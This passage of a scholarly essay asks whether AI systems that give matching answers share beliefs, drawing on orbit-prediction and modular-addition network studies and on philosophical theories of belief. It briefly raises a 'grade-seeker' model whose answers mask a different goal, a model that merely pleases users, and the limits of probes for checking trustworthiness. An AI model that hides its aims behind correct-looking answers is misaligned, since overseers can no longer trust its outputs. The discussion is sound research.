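A single network can also do very well at its task without having learned what an observer might assume it has. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It learned to predict each planet's next position, even in solar systems it had not seen. Its R², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999.

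Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, from the fact that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the orbits by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned anything like Newton's explanation.

Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests how a network generalizes from small datasets, whereas an ordinary probe reads its activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to infer one pattern rather than another when the data fit both. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which each label was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state of the system in Newtonian mechanics. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies'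 predictions for other orbits. If the network organized orbits by their Newtonian state, each copy would make similar predictions for orbits in similar states and usually different predictions for orbits in different states. Instead, the copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

They also trained the network to predict the strength of the force on a planet, and then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on neither the distance nor the other mass. Another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). To check that the data were good enough to reveal the law, they gave a very simple learning method the true masses and positions, and the search then recovered Newton's law from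 all five samples.

This is strong evidence that the network did not use a belief about gravity to predict orbits, but weaker evidence about what else it may have represented. The test measures what a network readily learns next, so it could miss information that the extra training doesn't use. The network might also have had an accurate model of the shapes of orbits, as Kepler did, without any belief about forces.

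Vafa and colleagues found signs of such a partial picture in networks trained on the board game Othello. These networks almost always chose legal moves. When one was trained to report the position of the pieces, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently kept track of as much of the board as it needed to choose a legal move. That was still useful for other tasks. After further training, a transformer that had learned from Othello games correctly identified the player with more pieces 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that had not learned from the games.

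In a small test, three general language models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) also made mostly poor force predictions. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the models may have learned Newton's law and failed to recognize that it applied.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit network's failure to the format of its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network began training with no information about which intervals were close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. As a result, it could not reliably work out the distances on which gravity depends.

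Liu and colleagues gave networks exact coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Networks that could use a long history of positions fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did, while those that could use only the most recent positions represented forces, as Newton did. An ellipse and a force are different things to represent, so these networks are better candidates for a difference in belief than two networks that do the same sum in different ways.

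### Two ways to add hours

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that had learned modular addition, which is how people add hours. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). The networks answered every sum correctly, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks used at least two different algorithms.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each number n is at an angle of 30n degrees, with coordinates (cos 30n°, sin 30n°). The number 8 is at 240 degrees, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, or (−1, 0).

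The clock algorithm adds the angles. The sum of 240 and 180 is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network finds this point by multiplying coordinates:

x = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

y = (−0.5)(0) + (−0.87)(−1) = 0.87

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives x = −0.75 and y = −0.43, a point inside the circle. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 has its average on the same line through the center, so the network has only to identify the line. In a simple version that Zhong and colleagues describe, it does this with absolute values and never multiplies one input by the other:

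α = |x| − |y| = 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 = (1.18 − 0.32)/1.41 = 0.61

Each possible answer c then gets the score α cos 30c° + β sin 30c°. The answer 2 scores highest at 0.69, followed by 3 at 0.61 and 1 at 0.58. Both algorithms therefore give 2.

The pizza algorithm can't distinguish the sums of pairs on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the center, and so do 2 and 8, although the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10. The networks in the study added numbers modulo 59, so no two numbers were exactly opposite. They also combined several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When the researchers restricted the pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right and failed on pairs a certain distance apart.

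Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in a network whose attention they had held constant, and the clock algorithm in one with ordinary attention, which can perform multiplication. In the first network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in scores, while the clock formula explained about 75 percent.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They analyzed whole groups of units together in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks, the inputs to these units formed the flat disc that comes from adding two points on a circle, as in the pizza algorithm. They argue that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. They found a different structure, a torus (the surface of a ring), in a network that received the two numbers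 side by side instead of added together.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the networks more abstractly. Each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining the groups leaves only one. At this level, the supposed clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm despite differences in detail. So whether two networks compute an answer the same way can depend on how detailed the description is, and inspecting a network may not yield a single explanation of it.

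None of these findings suggests that the networks disagree about 8 + 6. If a six-hour meeting starts at 8, one person may count forward six hours and another may add 8 and 6 and subtract 12, but both believe that it ends at 2. Different mechanisms are a reason to suspect different beliefs only if they would lead to different answers, or different reactions to new information, in some other case.

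### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a position in the picture and computes the color there. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every position, whereas it would be impossible to show a language model's output for every input.

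One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. The researchers trained a second network to copy the first one's output using stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. Both networks have the same arrangement of units and produce pictures that look identical.

The two networks differ greatly inside. In the bred network, the left-right symmetry of the skull appears in the early layers and lasts through the later ones, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network may open the mouth or close one eye, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that make no sense.

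Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network do what one piece could do for both sides of the picture, and entangled because a change to one feature also affects unrelated ones. They attribute the difference to the order of learning. People on Picbreeder had found symmetric pictures long before anyone bred a skull, so the skull inherited the symmetry.

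The example comes close to the strongest version of underdetermination, since no further test of the outputs could separate the two networks. Examining their internals separates them easily. Kumar and colleagues write that the bred network knows the skull is symmetric, which is generous for a program that only colors points. The symmetry reduces the computation it needs, but the network doesn't use the symmetry to infer anything.

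The same difference would matter more in a system that learns and reasons. Suppose one artist has memorized the two halves of a face separately, another has grasped that faces are symmetric, and both draw the same face. If someone then asks for a larger left eye, only the second artist is likely to enlarge the right eye as well. It is natural to say that the artists had different beliefs about faces all along, because they organized what they knew differently and therefore use new information differently. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large language models may have fractured representations too, but their direct comparisons involve only tiny networks and a few pictures.

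### Wider tests and larger models

BERT and the orbit network are tiny compared with current models, and the standard test for BERT was narrow. Wider tests or larger models might remove the differences.

Wider tests can reveal such differences, as HANS did for the BERT copies. McCoy and colleagues also suggest that training on a wider range of sentences would make copies less likely to differ. But HANS's designers had already guessed which shortcuts a model might learn, much as the examiner had to know about the grader's mistake. A wider test of outputs would also not help in the skulls example.

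Some evidence suggests that scale reduces these differences. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that copies of a model gave to the next token. After an earlier period of divergence, copies of larger models became more alike again late in training, while copies of the smallest models never did. The copies agreed less about rare words and content words, such as nouns, than about common words like "the". Agreement about content words would matter most for belief, since they carry most of a sentence's factual information.

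*PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pre-training runs of models with up to 410 million weights, found that performance was largely stable across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three copies of a model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 on a range of tasks. Their scores on a grammar test differed by at most 1.6 points, compared with a 66-point spread among the BERT copies on swapped sentences. However, three copies will usually show less variation than a hundred, and the grammar test was not designed to catch the shortcuts that HANS targets.

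Copies with similar scores can also give different answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two copies that are each right 60 percent of the time but agree on only 20 percent of their answers. This is possible only if each copy is right about every question that the other gets wrong.

Experiments like the one on BERT are rare for large models because, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out, even fine-tuning them repeatedly is expensive. The evidence that scale reduces variation therefore comes mostly from models much smaller than the ones people now use.

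Some results suggest that making models larger is not enough to solve this problem. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a much larger image classifier. These did better on average than copies of the smaller one, but their accuracy still varied, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 on photographs with very low contrast. In a simplified version of the orbit problem, Liu and colleagues found that giving each token a longer list of numbers did little to improve a network's map of space, while using fewer, larger intervals improved it greatly.

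It is also hard to tell from a larger model's answers whether an internal division has disappeared. Kumar and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three trials. When they asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it wrongly answered ten every time. The later GPT-4 got both right, but it could have done so with a single learned procedure for adding things of any kind or with separate procedures that now both work.

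Even if all copies of a large model gave the same answers everywhere, they might share a mistake. The BERT copies hardly varied on passive sentences, where none of them scored above 4 percent. They nearly always judged that "the senators were helped by the managers" implies "the senators helped the managers." Agreement between copies shows that training reliably produces a certain result, but that result may be a shortcut or an unintended aim.

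## Theories of belief and what they say about systems that behave alike

What a belief is partly determines whether two systems that behave alike also believe alike. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being ready to act and react in certain ways. Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behavior. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that carries content and plays a certain causal role. The theories differ most about systems that would behave alike in every possible situation, as the two skull networks do for every position in the picture.

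### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

A disposition is how a system would respond in given circumstances, whether or not they arise. Salt in a dry jar is disposed to dissolve in water. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle analyzed belief in these terms in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so, agree when others say so, draw conclusions from it, skate warily, and imagine accidents. For Ryle, the belief consists in this whole pattern of dispositions, with no hidden state behind it.

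Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defends a broader version that also counts dispositions to feel and think. A person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys a pair. These dispositions hold only if nothing interferes. The person might keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings, or wear the dungarees to put off a suitor. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits such as extraversion, which is a matter of how someone tends to act and feel, whatever brain structure produces the tendency.

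On this theory, two systems can have different beliefs even if all their outputs so far have matched, because their dispositions include how they would answer questions nobody has asked. The truth-teller and the grade-seeker would give different answers about the Great Wall, so they already differ. Two systems with all the same dispositions have the same beliefs, however different they are inside. A behaviorist, who counts only outward behavior, would say this even of a being made of solid balsa wood, if such a thing could behave like a person. But Schwitzgebel would count a wooden being that felt nothing as a borderline believer at best.

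Critics object that this account is unscientific. Saying that a skater slowed down because of a disposition to slow down on thin ice explains little, whereas a psychologist might explain how the skater stored and retrieved the information. Schwitzgebel replies that such work explains how humans come to have the dispositions, and that a definition built on human machinery would rule out aliens and AI systems in advance. Suppose Trina believes that the dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has the same dispositions but different machinery. You would want a word for what they share, and "belief" is the obvious one. The reply is good if the purpose of attributing beliefs is to predict what people will say, do and feel. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to repair or alter a system. The skull networks respond very differently from each other when someone changes a single weight, and a list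 of their responses to inputs omits that difference.

Schwitzgebel sets consciousness aside for AI and defines belief*, which requires only the right behavior and any thinking that can be defined in terms of behavior. A model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it in other answers, rarely denies it or pleads ignorance, draws the obvious conclusions, and keeps doing so unless it gets contrary evidence. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. A model that answers like this has no belief* on the matter. Later models make fewer such mistakes, but Schwitzgebel expects no sharp line between the beliefs* a model has and the topics on which it wavers.

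### Belief as the best interpretation

Interpretationism grew out of a question Donald Davidson asked in 1973, which was how an interpreter could work out what a speaker believes and means with no prior knowledge of either. What people say depends on both, so the interpreter has to assume something about one to infer the other. Davidson's principle of charity is to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and right about their surroundings.

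David Lewis restated the puzzle in 1974 with an imaginary subject named Karl. The task is to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the facts about him as a physical system. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter can use only Karl's behavior, while Lewis's may also use what happens inside him.

Interpretationists usually define belief and desire together. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's definition. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. For example, a woman who takes an umbrella may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, because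 the umbrella would keep her dry if it rained.

Daniel Dennett called the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent the intentional stance. In a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), he wrote that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". In "Real Patterns" (1991), he addressed whether such beliefs are real or only convenient fictions, using pictures of stripes partly hidden by random noise. Suppose a picture has 900 black or white dots arranged in stripes, and someone flips a tenth of them at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes takes a few bits, and encoding the exceptions takes about 420 more. The stripes are a real pattern because they make the shorter description possible. Dennett thought beliefs are real in the same way, since they let us predict a great deal of behavior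 from a short description, with some errors.

Dennett accepted that, on his theory, two interpreters might find different patterns in one person's behavior, tolerate different errors, and even make different predictions, with no deeper fact to determine which of them had found the person's real beliefs.

Interpretationists agree with dispositionalists that two systems that have behaved alike so far can differ in belief, because the best interpretation has to fit what a system would do as well as what it has done. If two systems have all the same dispositions and the same surroundings, Davidson and Dennett have no basis for attributing different beliefs to them. Lewis does, because the physical facts that constrain his interpreter include the systems' internal workings.

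The main objection to interpretationism is that it implies nearly everything has beliefs. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that it over-ascribes mental states to artificial systems. One could even interpret a stone as wanting to stay where it is and believing it is already there. Dennett could reply that the stone's weight and position predict its behavior just as well, so ascribing beliefs to it adds nothing. He was willing to say, though, that a thermostat has beliefs of a very minimal kind.

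This reply seems to make belief depend on which other methods of prediction are available. A being that could follow every calculation in a language model could predict the next token without attributing beliefs to the model. Chalmers answers a version of this worry by arguing that an explanation in terms of algorithms would not reveal the system's reasons and could miss generalizations. For example, a model that believes a file is missing may search for the file, write a new one, or ask the user. These outputs involve different calculations, and it is hard to see what they have in common without mentioning the belief.

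### Belief as an internal state

Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism requires more for belief than a pattern in behavior. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he proposed that to believe it is raining is to have an internal representation that means it is raining, and to stand in a particular computational relation to it. Someone who stood in a different relation to the same representation would want it to rain, or fear that it would. On this view, reasoning happens when some representations cause others. For example, representing that the match is off if it rains, and that it is raining, causes a person to represent that the match is off.

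Goldstein and Levinstein explain in the 2024 version of their paper that Fodor requires, among other things, that a representation have causal powers. Information that an outsider could extract but that has no effect within the system would not count as a representation.

On a representationalist view, two systems that have produced the same outputs so far may still differ in belief, because they may have different states that would lead to different outputs later. Even two systems with all the same dispositions may differ in belief, because one may have a state that represents rain while the other produces the same outputs without such a state. But a difference in mechanism alone does not imply a difference in belief. Two people can store the same belief in different groups of neurons, and two networks can add hours in different ways and still get the same sum.

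Dennett raised a well-known difficulty for this theory. In his example, a programmer says that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. This description is useful to anyone playing against the program, but nothing in the program represents a rule about moving the queen early. The habit emerges from many other instructions. Fodor replied that a system can follow a rule without representing it, but must represent the information it reasons about, such as the positions of the pieces. On this view, the program has no belief about when to move its queen, even though it is useful to talk as if it did.

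The reply is plausible for the chess program but harder to extend to ordinary beliefs. Most people believe that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, though few have ever thought about it. Representationalists can say that people work this out from stored beliefs when asked. They then have to decide which beliefs people already had and which they formed in answering. Schwitzgebel thinks the theory itself creates the puzzle of how to count stored beliefs.

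### A machine with every conversation in it

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block uses a thought experiment to challenge the idea that intelligence is a capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

1. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing, so only a finite number have one party responding sensibly throughout.
2. A machine could store all of these. At each turn, it would find a stored conversation that begins like the present one and copy out the next line.
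3. The machine could therefore respond sensibly to anything a judge typed within the hour.
4. The machine would not be intelligent, because it only looks up replies that its programmers chose.
5. So a capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence. How a system produces its responses matters too.

Block calls the conclusion psychologism. Elsewhere he illustrates it with bodily movements, noting that the same motions could be throwing if they had one mental cause and a dance to get ants off if they had another.

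The argument extends to belief if we replace the fourth premise with the claim that the machine does not believe what it types. A representationalist has good reason to accept this premise. The machine has no single state about whales that helps produce all its replies about them. It has a vast number of separate lines in its table, and changing one would not change the others. A behaviorist has to reject the premise or insist on dispositions that last longer than an hour, in which case Block can make the table longer. Schwitzgebel can say that the machine is at most a borderline case of belief if it has no experiences. Davidson and Dennett are in much the same position as the behaviorist, unless they add a condition about how a system produces its behavior.

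A real network could not work like this machine. If a judge has just ten sensible choices for each token, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. To respond sensibly to most messages, it has to compress by using the same stored information and computations in many different conversations. This reuse makes it more like a system with a state about whales than the lookup table is. Broad success in conversation is therefore strong evidence that an actual system is not a pure lookup table.

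This doesn't refute Block, whose argument is about what intelligence is. If intelligence were only a matter of responding sensibly, even an impossibly large table would be intelligent. Compression also doesn't guarantee that a system has the beliefs an observer expects. The BERT copies compressed their training into a shortcut based on shared words, and the orbit network predicted planets' orbits without Newton's law.

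A network can also memorize part of its task. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned modular addition. At first the network memorized its training examples, getting all of them right and most new sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method, and then it discarded the memorized answers. It gave the same answers to the training examples early and late, at first mostly by lookup and later by calculation. Unlike Block's machine and a person, the two stages were easy to tell apart with new sums.

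### Pain that nobody shows

Block imagines behavior without the mental state that normally produces it. Hilary Putnam's "Brains and Behavior" (1963) argues against behaviorism with the reverse case, in which people feel pain but don't show it. These "super-Spartans" have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. They feel pain as badly as anyone and hate it, but if they mention it, they do so in a calm and pleasant voice. Putnam then imagines people who won't even admit to feeling pain, and whose children are eventually born with the same attitude.

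A dispositionalist can reply that the super-Spartans still have the right dispositions but suppress them, and would cry out if they stopped valuing composure. But valuing composure is itself a mental state, so the behaviorist has not defined pain through behavior alone. Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism handles this case better because it counts the disposition to feel pain as well as the disposition to show it. It also allows excuses for missing behavior, such as paralysis.

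The case is hardest for Davidson and Dennett when we compare someone who hides all pain with someone who feels none and lives by the same code. The two could have the same outward dispositions. A representationalist can look for an internal state that injuries cause, that makes the person want relief, and that takes effort to hide. Putnam imagined visitors who discover the pain by decoding waves from the sufferers' brains.

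Unlike pain, a belief need not feel like anything, so an appeal to experience may not help. Suppose that training stopped a language model from ever expressing or acting on a claim, under any prompt, but left a representation of the claim in its activations. Dispositionalists and most interpretationists would conclude that the model had lost the belief. For representationalists, the answer would depend on what the representation still did. If it affected nothing, it would fail Fodor's causal requirement, so it would not be a belief on his view either. The super-Spartans' pain is a better candidate for a hidden mental state because it still affects what they want.

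### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) raises a problem for determining what a belief is about. Quine imagines a linguist learning a language unrelated to any other. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word might mean "undetached part of a rabbit", or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its parts and one of its stages. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", which might mean "part of the same animal as". Quine argued that incompatible translations can fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, given enough adjustments to how other words are translated.

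The truth-teller and the grade-seeker would answer some question differently, even if nobody has asked it. Quine's rival translations fit all possible behavior equally well, so no amount of behavior would help the linguist choose between them. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which is right. Davidson compared the rival translations to temperature scales. Saying that it is 20 degrees Celsius doesn't conflict with saying that it is 68 degrees Fahrenheit, because both record the same facts. Lewis, by contrast, wrote that if all the known constraints ever allowed two perfect but different solutions for Karl, that would prove only that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints.

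The comparison with temperature works well for rabbits and rabbit parts because hardly anything depends on which we choose. But anyone trying to help Armstrong and Mindermann's chess champion would need to know whether the champion wants to win or lose, so the comparison works badly there.

Representationalists who look inside the speaker for the answer still need a theory of what makes an internal state about rabbits. If the theory is that rabbits cause the state, the state could equally be about undetached rabbit parts, which are present whenever rabbits are. Chalmers describes two kinds of principle that philosophers use here. Information principles tie a state's content to what the state correlates with, and use principles tie it to the thoughts and behavior that the state produces. Information principles suit perception better than abstract ideas such as democracy, and use principles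 often leave several contents possible, so many recent theories combine the two.

### Interpreting a language model

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop an interpretationist argument that language models have beliefs. They begin with a rival view, on which a model is like a library or a photocopier that passes on what people have written. This view can account for much new text. For example, a simple program might replace "Shakespeare" with "Plato" in the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The result is false and perhaps new, but it gets its meaning from the human text the program used.

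The rival view has more trouble when a model makes up a name for something new. Nobody in the training data used the name for that thing, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the data. The difficulty disappears if the model intended to name the thing. Lederman and Mahowald argue that interpretationists can accept this explanation fairly easily, because it doesn't require the model to be conscious or any particular part of the network to correspond to the intention. The argument depends on interpretationism, and someone who rejects that theory could look for another source of reference, such as the user who asks for the name and then adopts it.

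Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, provide more behavior to interpret. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, a coding agent can divide a goal into smaller ones, edit several files, run tests, and change its plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes the error is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. They also give reasons for caution about this explanation. The goal comes from the user's instructions, an agent may start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its training, its developer's prompt, and its user's prompt may favor different behavior.

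They consider instability the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models. If slight changes of wording lead a model to behave very differently, it is hard to see its outputs as means to a single goal. One response is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to achieve it. The same shifting answers are therefore consistent with many short-lived agents, a single agent with settled beliefs that tries to please the user, and a system with no beliefs at all.

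Goldstein and Levinstein make a stronger case that models have internal representations. They argue that some internal states carry information about the world, affect the output, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection during training. Their main example is a network that learned Othello from lists of moves alone. A probe could read the contents of the squares from the network's activations with a 1.7 percent error rate. The network also played equally well in a quarter of the game that was left out of its training, which it could not have done by memorizing games. Vafa and colleagues' Othello experiments suggest that such a representation of the board may include only as much detail as the task requires.

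Even for Fodor, a representation is a belief only if it also guides behavior in the right way, so unstable dispositions to act are a problem for representationalists too. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it remains open whether models' dispositions are stable enough. They expect representationalists to settle this more easily, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but comparatively little evidence about its behavior.

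Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are less optimistic about probes. A probe that seems to detect what a model takes to be true could equally be detecting what most people think, or what the model merely accepts for some purpose. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same when only the practical stakes change, so researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe how the model behaves. This is a good objection to relying on probes alone, but it doesn't show that behavior would be enough, because these tests are partly meant to reveal what role the internal state plays.

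### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief", which can be used without first settling what belief is. A system has a quasi-belief if one can interpret its behavior, by an appropriate method, as showing the corresponding belief. Interpretationists would use the same condition to define belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define quasi-belief. A programmer can then say that a model quasi-believes it is writing for Linux, and predict which commands it will use, without claiming that it really believes anything.

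Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about them. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a language model differ in kind, not degree, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide which systems have actual beliefs. Chalmers could accept that ELIZA has a few quasi-desires, since he already allows that a thermostat has representations and goals in some sense, though perhaps not beliefs and desires. The term "quasi-desire" doesn't mark the difference Congdon has in mind, and Chalmers did not design it to do so.

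Quasi-belief also doesn't solve the original problem, because an examiner who has seen only the 100 easy answers can attribute either the truth-teller's quasi-desires or the grade-seeker's.

### Whether belief requires norms

Another argument would rule out beliefs in language models regardless of their behavior. Many philosophers think beliefs are by nature subject to norms, such as the norm that a belief ought to be true. It is a mistake to believe that the Moon is hollow, but not to suppose it for the sake of argument. Hernandez Flowerman argues that if belief involves such a norm, even one that holds only trivially, as part of the concept of belief, then the structure of language models prevents them from having beliefs.

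The argument has no force for those who think that belief has no norms of its own, as Papineau (2013) does in *There Are No Norms of Belief*. There are good reasons to form some beliefs and avoid others, but Papineau thinks they come from more general values, such as moral or personal ones.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related argument based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton. The argument is that a system has a belief only if it ought to revise that belief given strong contrary evidence, and that it ought to do so only if it can. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it may seem unable to revise anything. They reply that a model does learn within a conversation, for instance when a user corrects it or gives it examples. They concede that this reply may apply only to beliefs active in a particular conversation, which depend on activations, and not to any standing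 beliefs in the weights.

Their reply shows that a model can do some of what the norm requires, but not that the norm applies to the model. A thermostat can correct its reading, but nobody thinks it has a duty to. If having beliefs does require being subject to such a norm, two systems with the same dispositions might differ in whether they have beliefs, because only one is subject to it. Observing their behavior could show whether they revise their answers, but not whether they ought to.

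### Whether there is a unique list to recover

Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a thought logger, a program that would record another system's important attitudes over time. For a system playing chess, the logger might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. The logger could draw on the system's algorithm, activations and environment as well as its behavior. Researchers have no reliable method for this yet, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

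*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises the possibility that such a program has no unique log to recover. According to interpretationism, a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation attributes to it. Quine and Davidson gave reasons to think that several incompatible interpretations can be equally good, even if the interpreter assumes that the system is ideally rational. If both claims are true, the log depends partly on the interpreter's choices. The paper concludes that anyone who wants a unique log must either give up interpretationism or justify stricter constraints on interpretation.

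The confident and undecided answerers from the earlier quiz have different credences in the same statement but always make the same choices, so an interpreter who sees only their choices could attribute either credence to each of them.

A cautious logger could record only what all the best interpretations have in common. For the two answerers, that would be the products of credence and value. For Quine's speakers, it would be that there is a rabbit nearby, or something equivalent. But such a log would omit the credence itself and, for the chess champion, whether the champion wants to win. Someone checking whether an AI is trustworthy would most want to see these entries. The argument is strongest against interpreters who rely on behavior alone. The paper gives no example of an AI agent whose internal workings leave two such interpretations equally good, so it shows only that thought logging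 might fail.

The theories therefore give different reasons for doubting that matching answers show matching beliefs. For dispositionalists, and for interpretationists like Davidson and Dennett, the main reason is that observers see only part of a system's behavior. On these views, wider tests reduce the doubt, and if several interpretations still fit everything the system would do, there may be nothing more to find out. For representationalists, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one has an internal state that amounts to the belief, so even a complete record of what they would say and do may not settle what they believe.

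## What consistent answers show

Dispositionalists, interpretationists and representationalists all expect a belief to affect more than one answer. Someone who believes that it will rain tomorrow should say so however you phrase the question, deny that the day will be dry, and take an umbrella. Researchers therefore test whether a language model's answers are consistent with each other, which they can often do without knowing the right answers. Answers can be consistent in four main ways, and a model's answers can be consistent in one way but not the next.

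| Kind of consistency | What it requires | A model that passes this test and fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| Under paraphrase | The same answer to every wording of a question | It says in every wording that Paris is the capital of France, and in every wording that Lyon is. |
| Logical | Answers to different questions that could all be true together | It says that tomorrow will be rainy and not dry, but gives rain 80 percent and a dry day 40 percent. |
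| Coherence of probabilities | Numbers that obey the laws of probability | It gives rain 80 percent and a dry day 20 percent, then bets on a dry day at even odds. |
| Between stated probability and choice | Choices that make sense given the stated probabilities and the goal | There is no next test here, and the truth-teller and the grade-seeker could both pass all four. |

### Tests that need no answer key

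An early study, *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021), tested whether BERT and similar models fill in a blank the same way when the sentence is paraphrased. For example, the models had to name the network that completes "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". The study used 328 such patterns for 38 relations. Its consistency score is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. If a model answers Showtime to three wordings and NBC to a fourth, three of the six pairs agree, so the score is 50 percent.

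The large version of BERT scored 61.1 percent for consistency. It was more consistent on facts that it got right in at least one wording (65.2 percent) than on facts it never got right (48.1 percent), so consistency was somewhat associated with knowledge. But Elazar and colleagues also tested a trivial program that always gives the most common answer for a relation, so it would assign every television series to the same network. This program was 100 percent consistent and 23.1 percent accurate.

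*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests models on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup should give the team at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. When two answers break a rule like this, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. The table gives the share of tests in which two OpenAI models broke a rule badly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

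| Check | What should hold | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the probability. | 30.8% | 12.5% |
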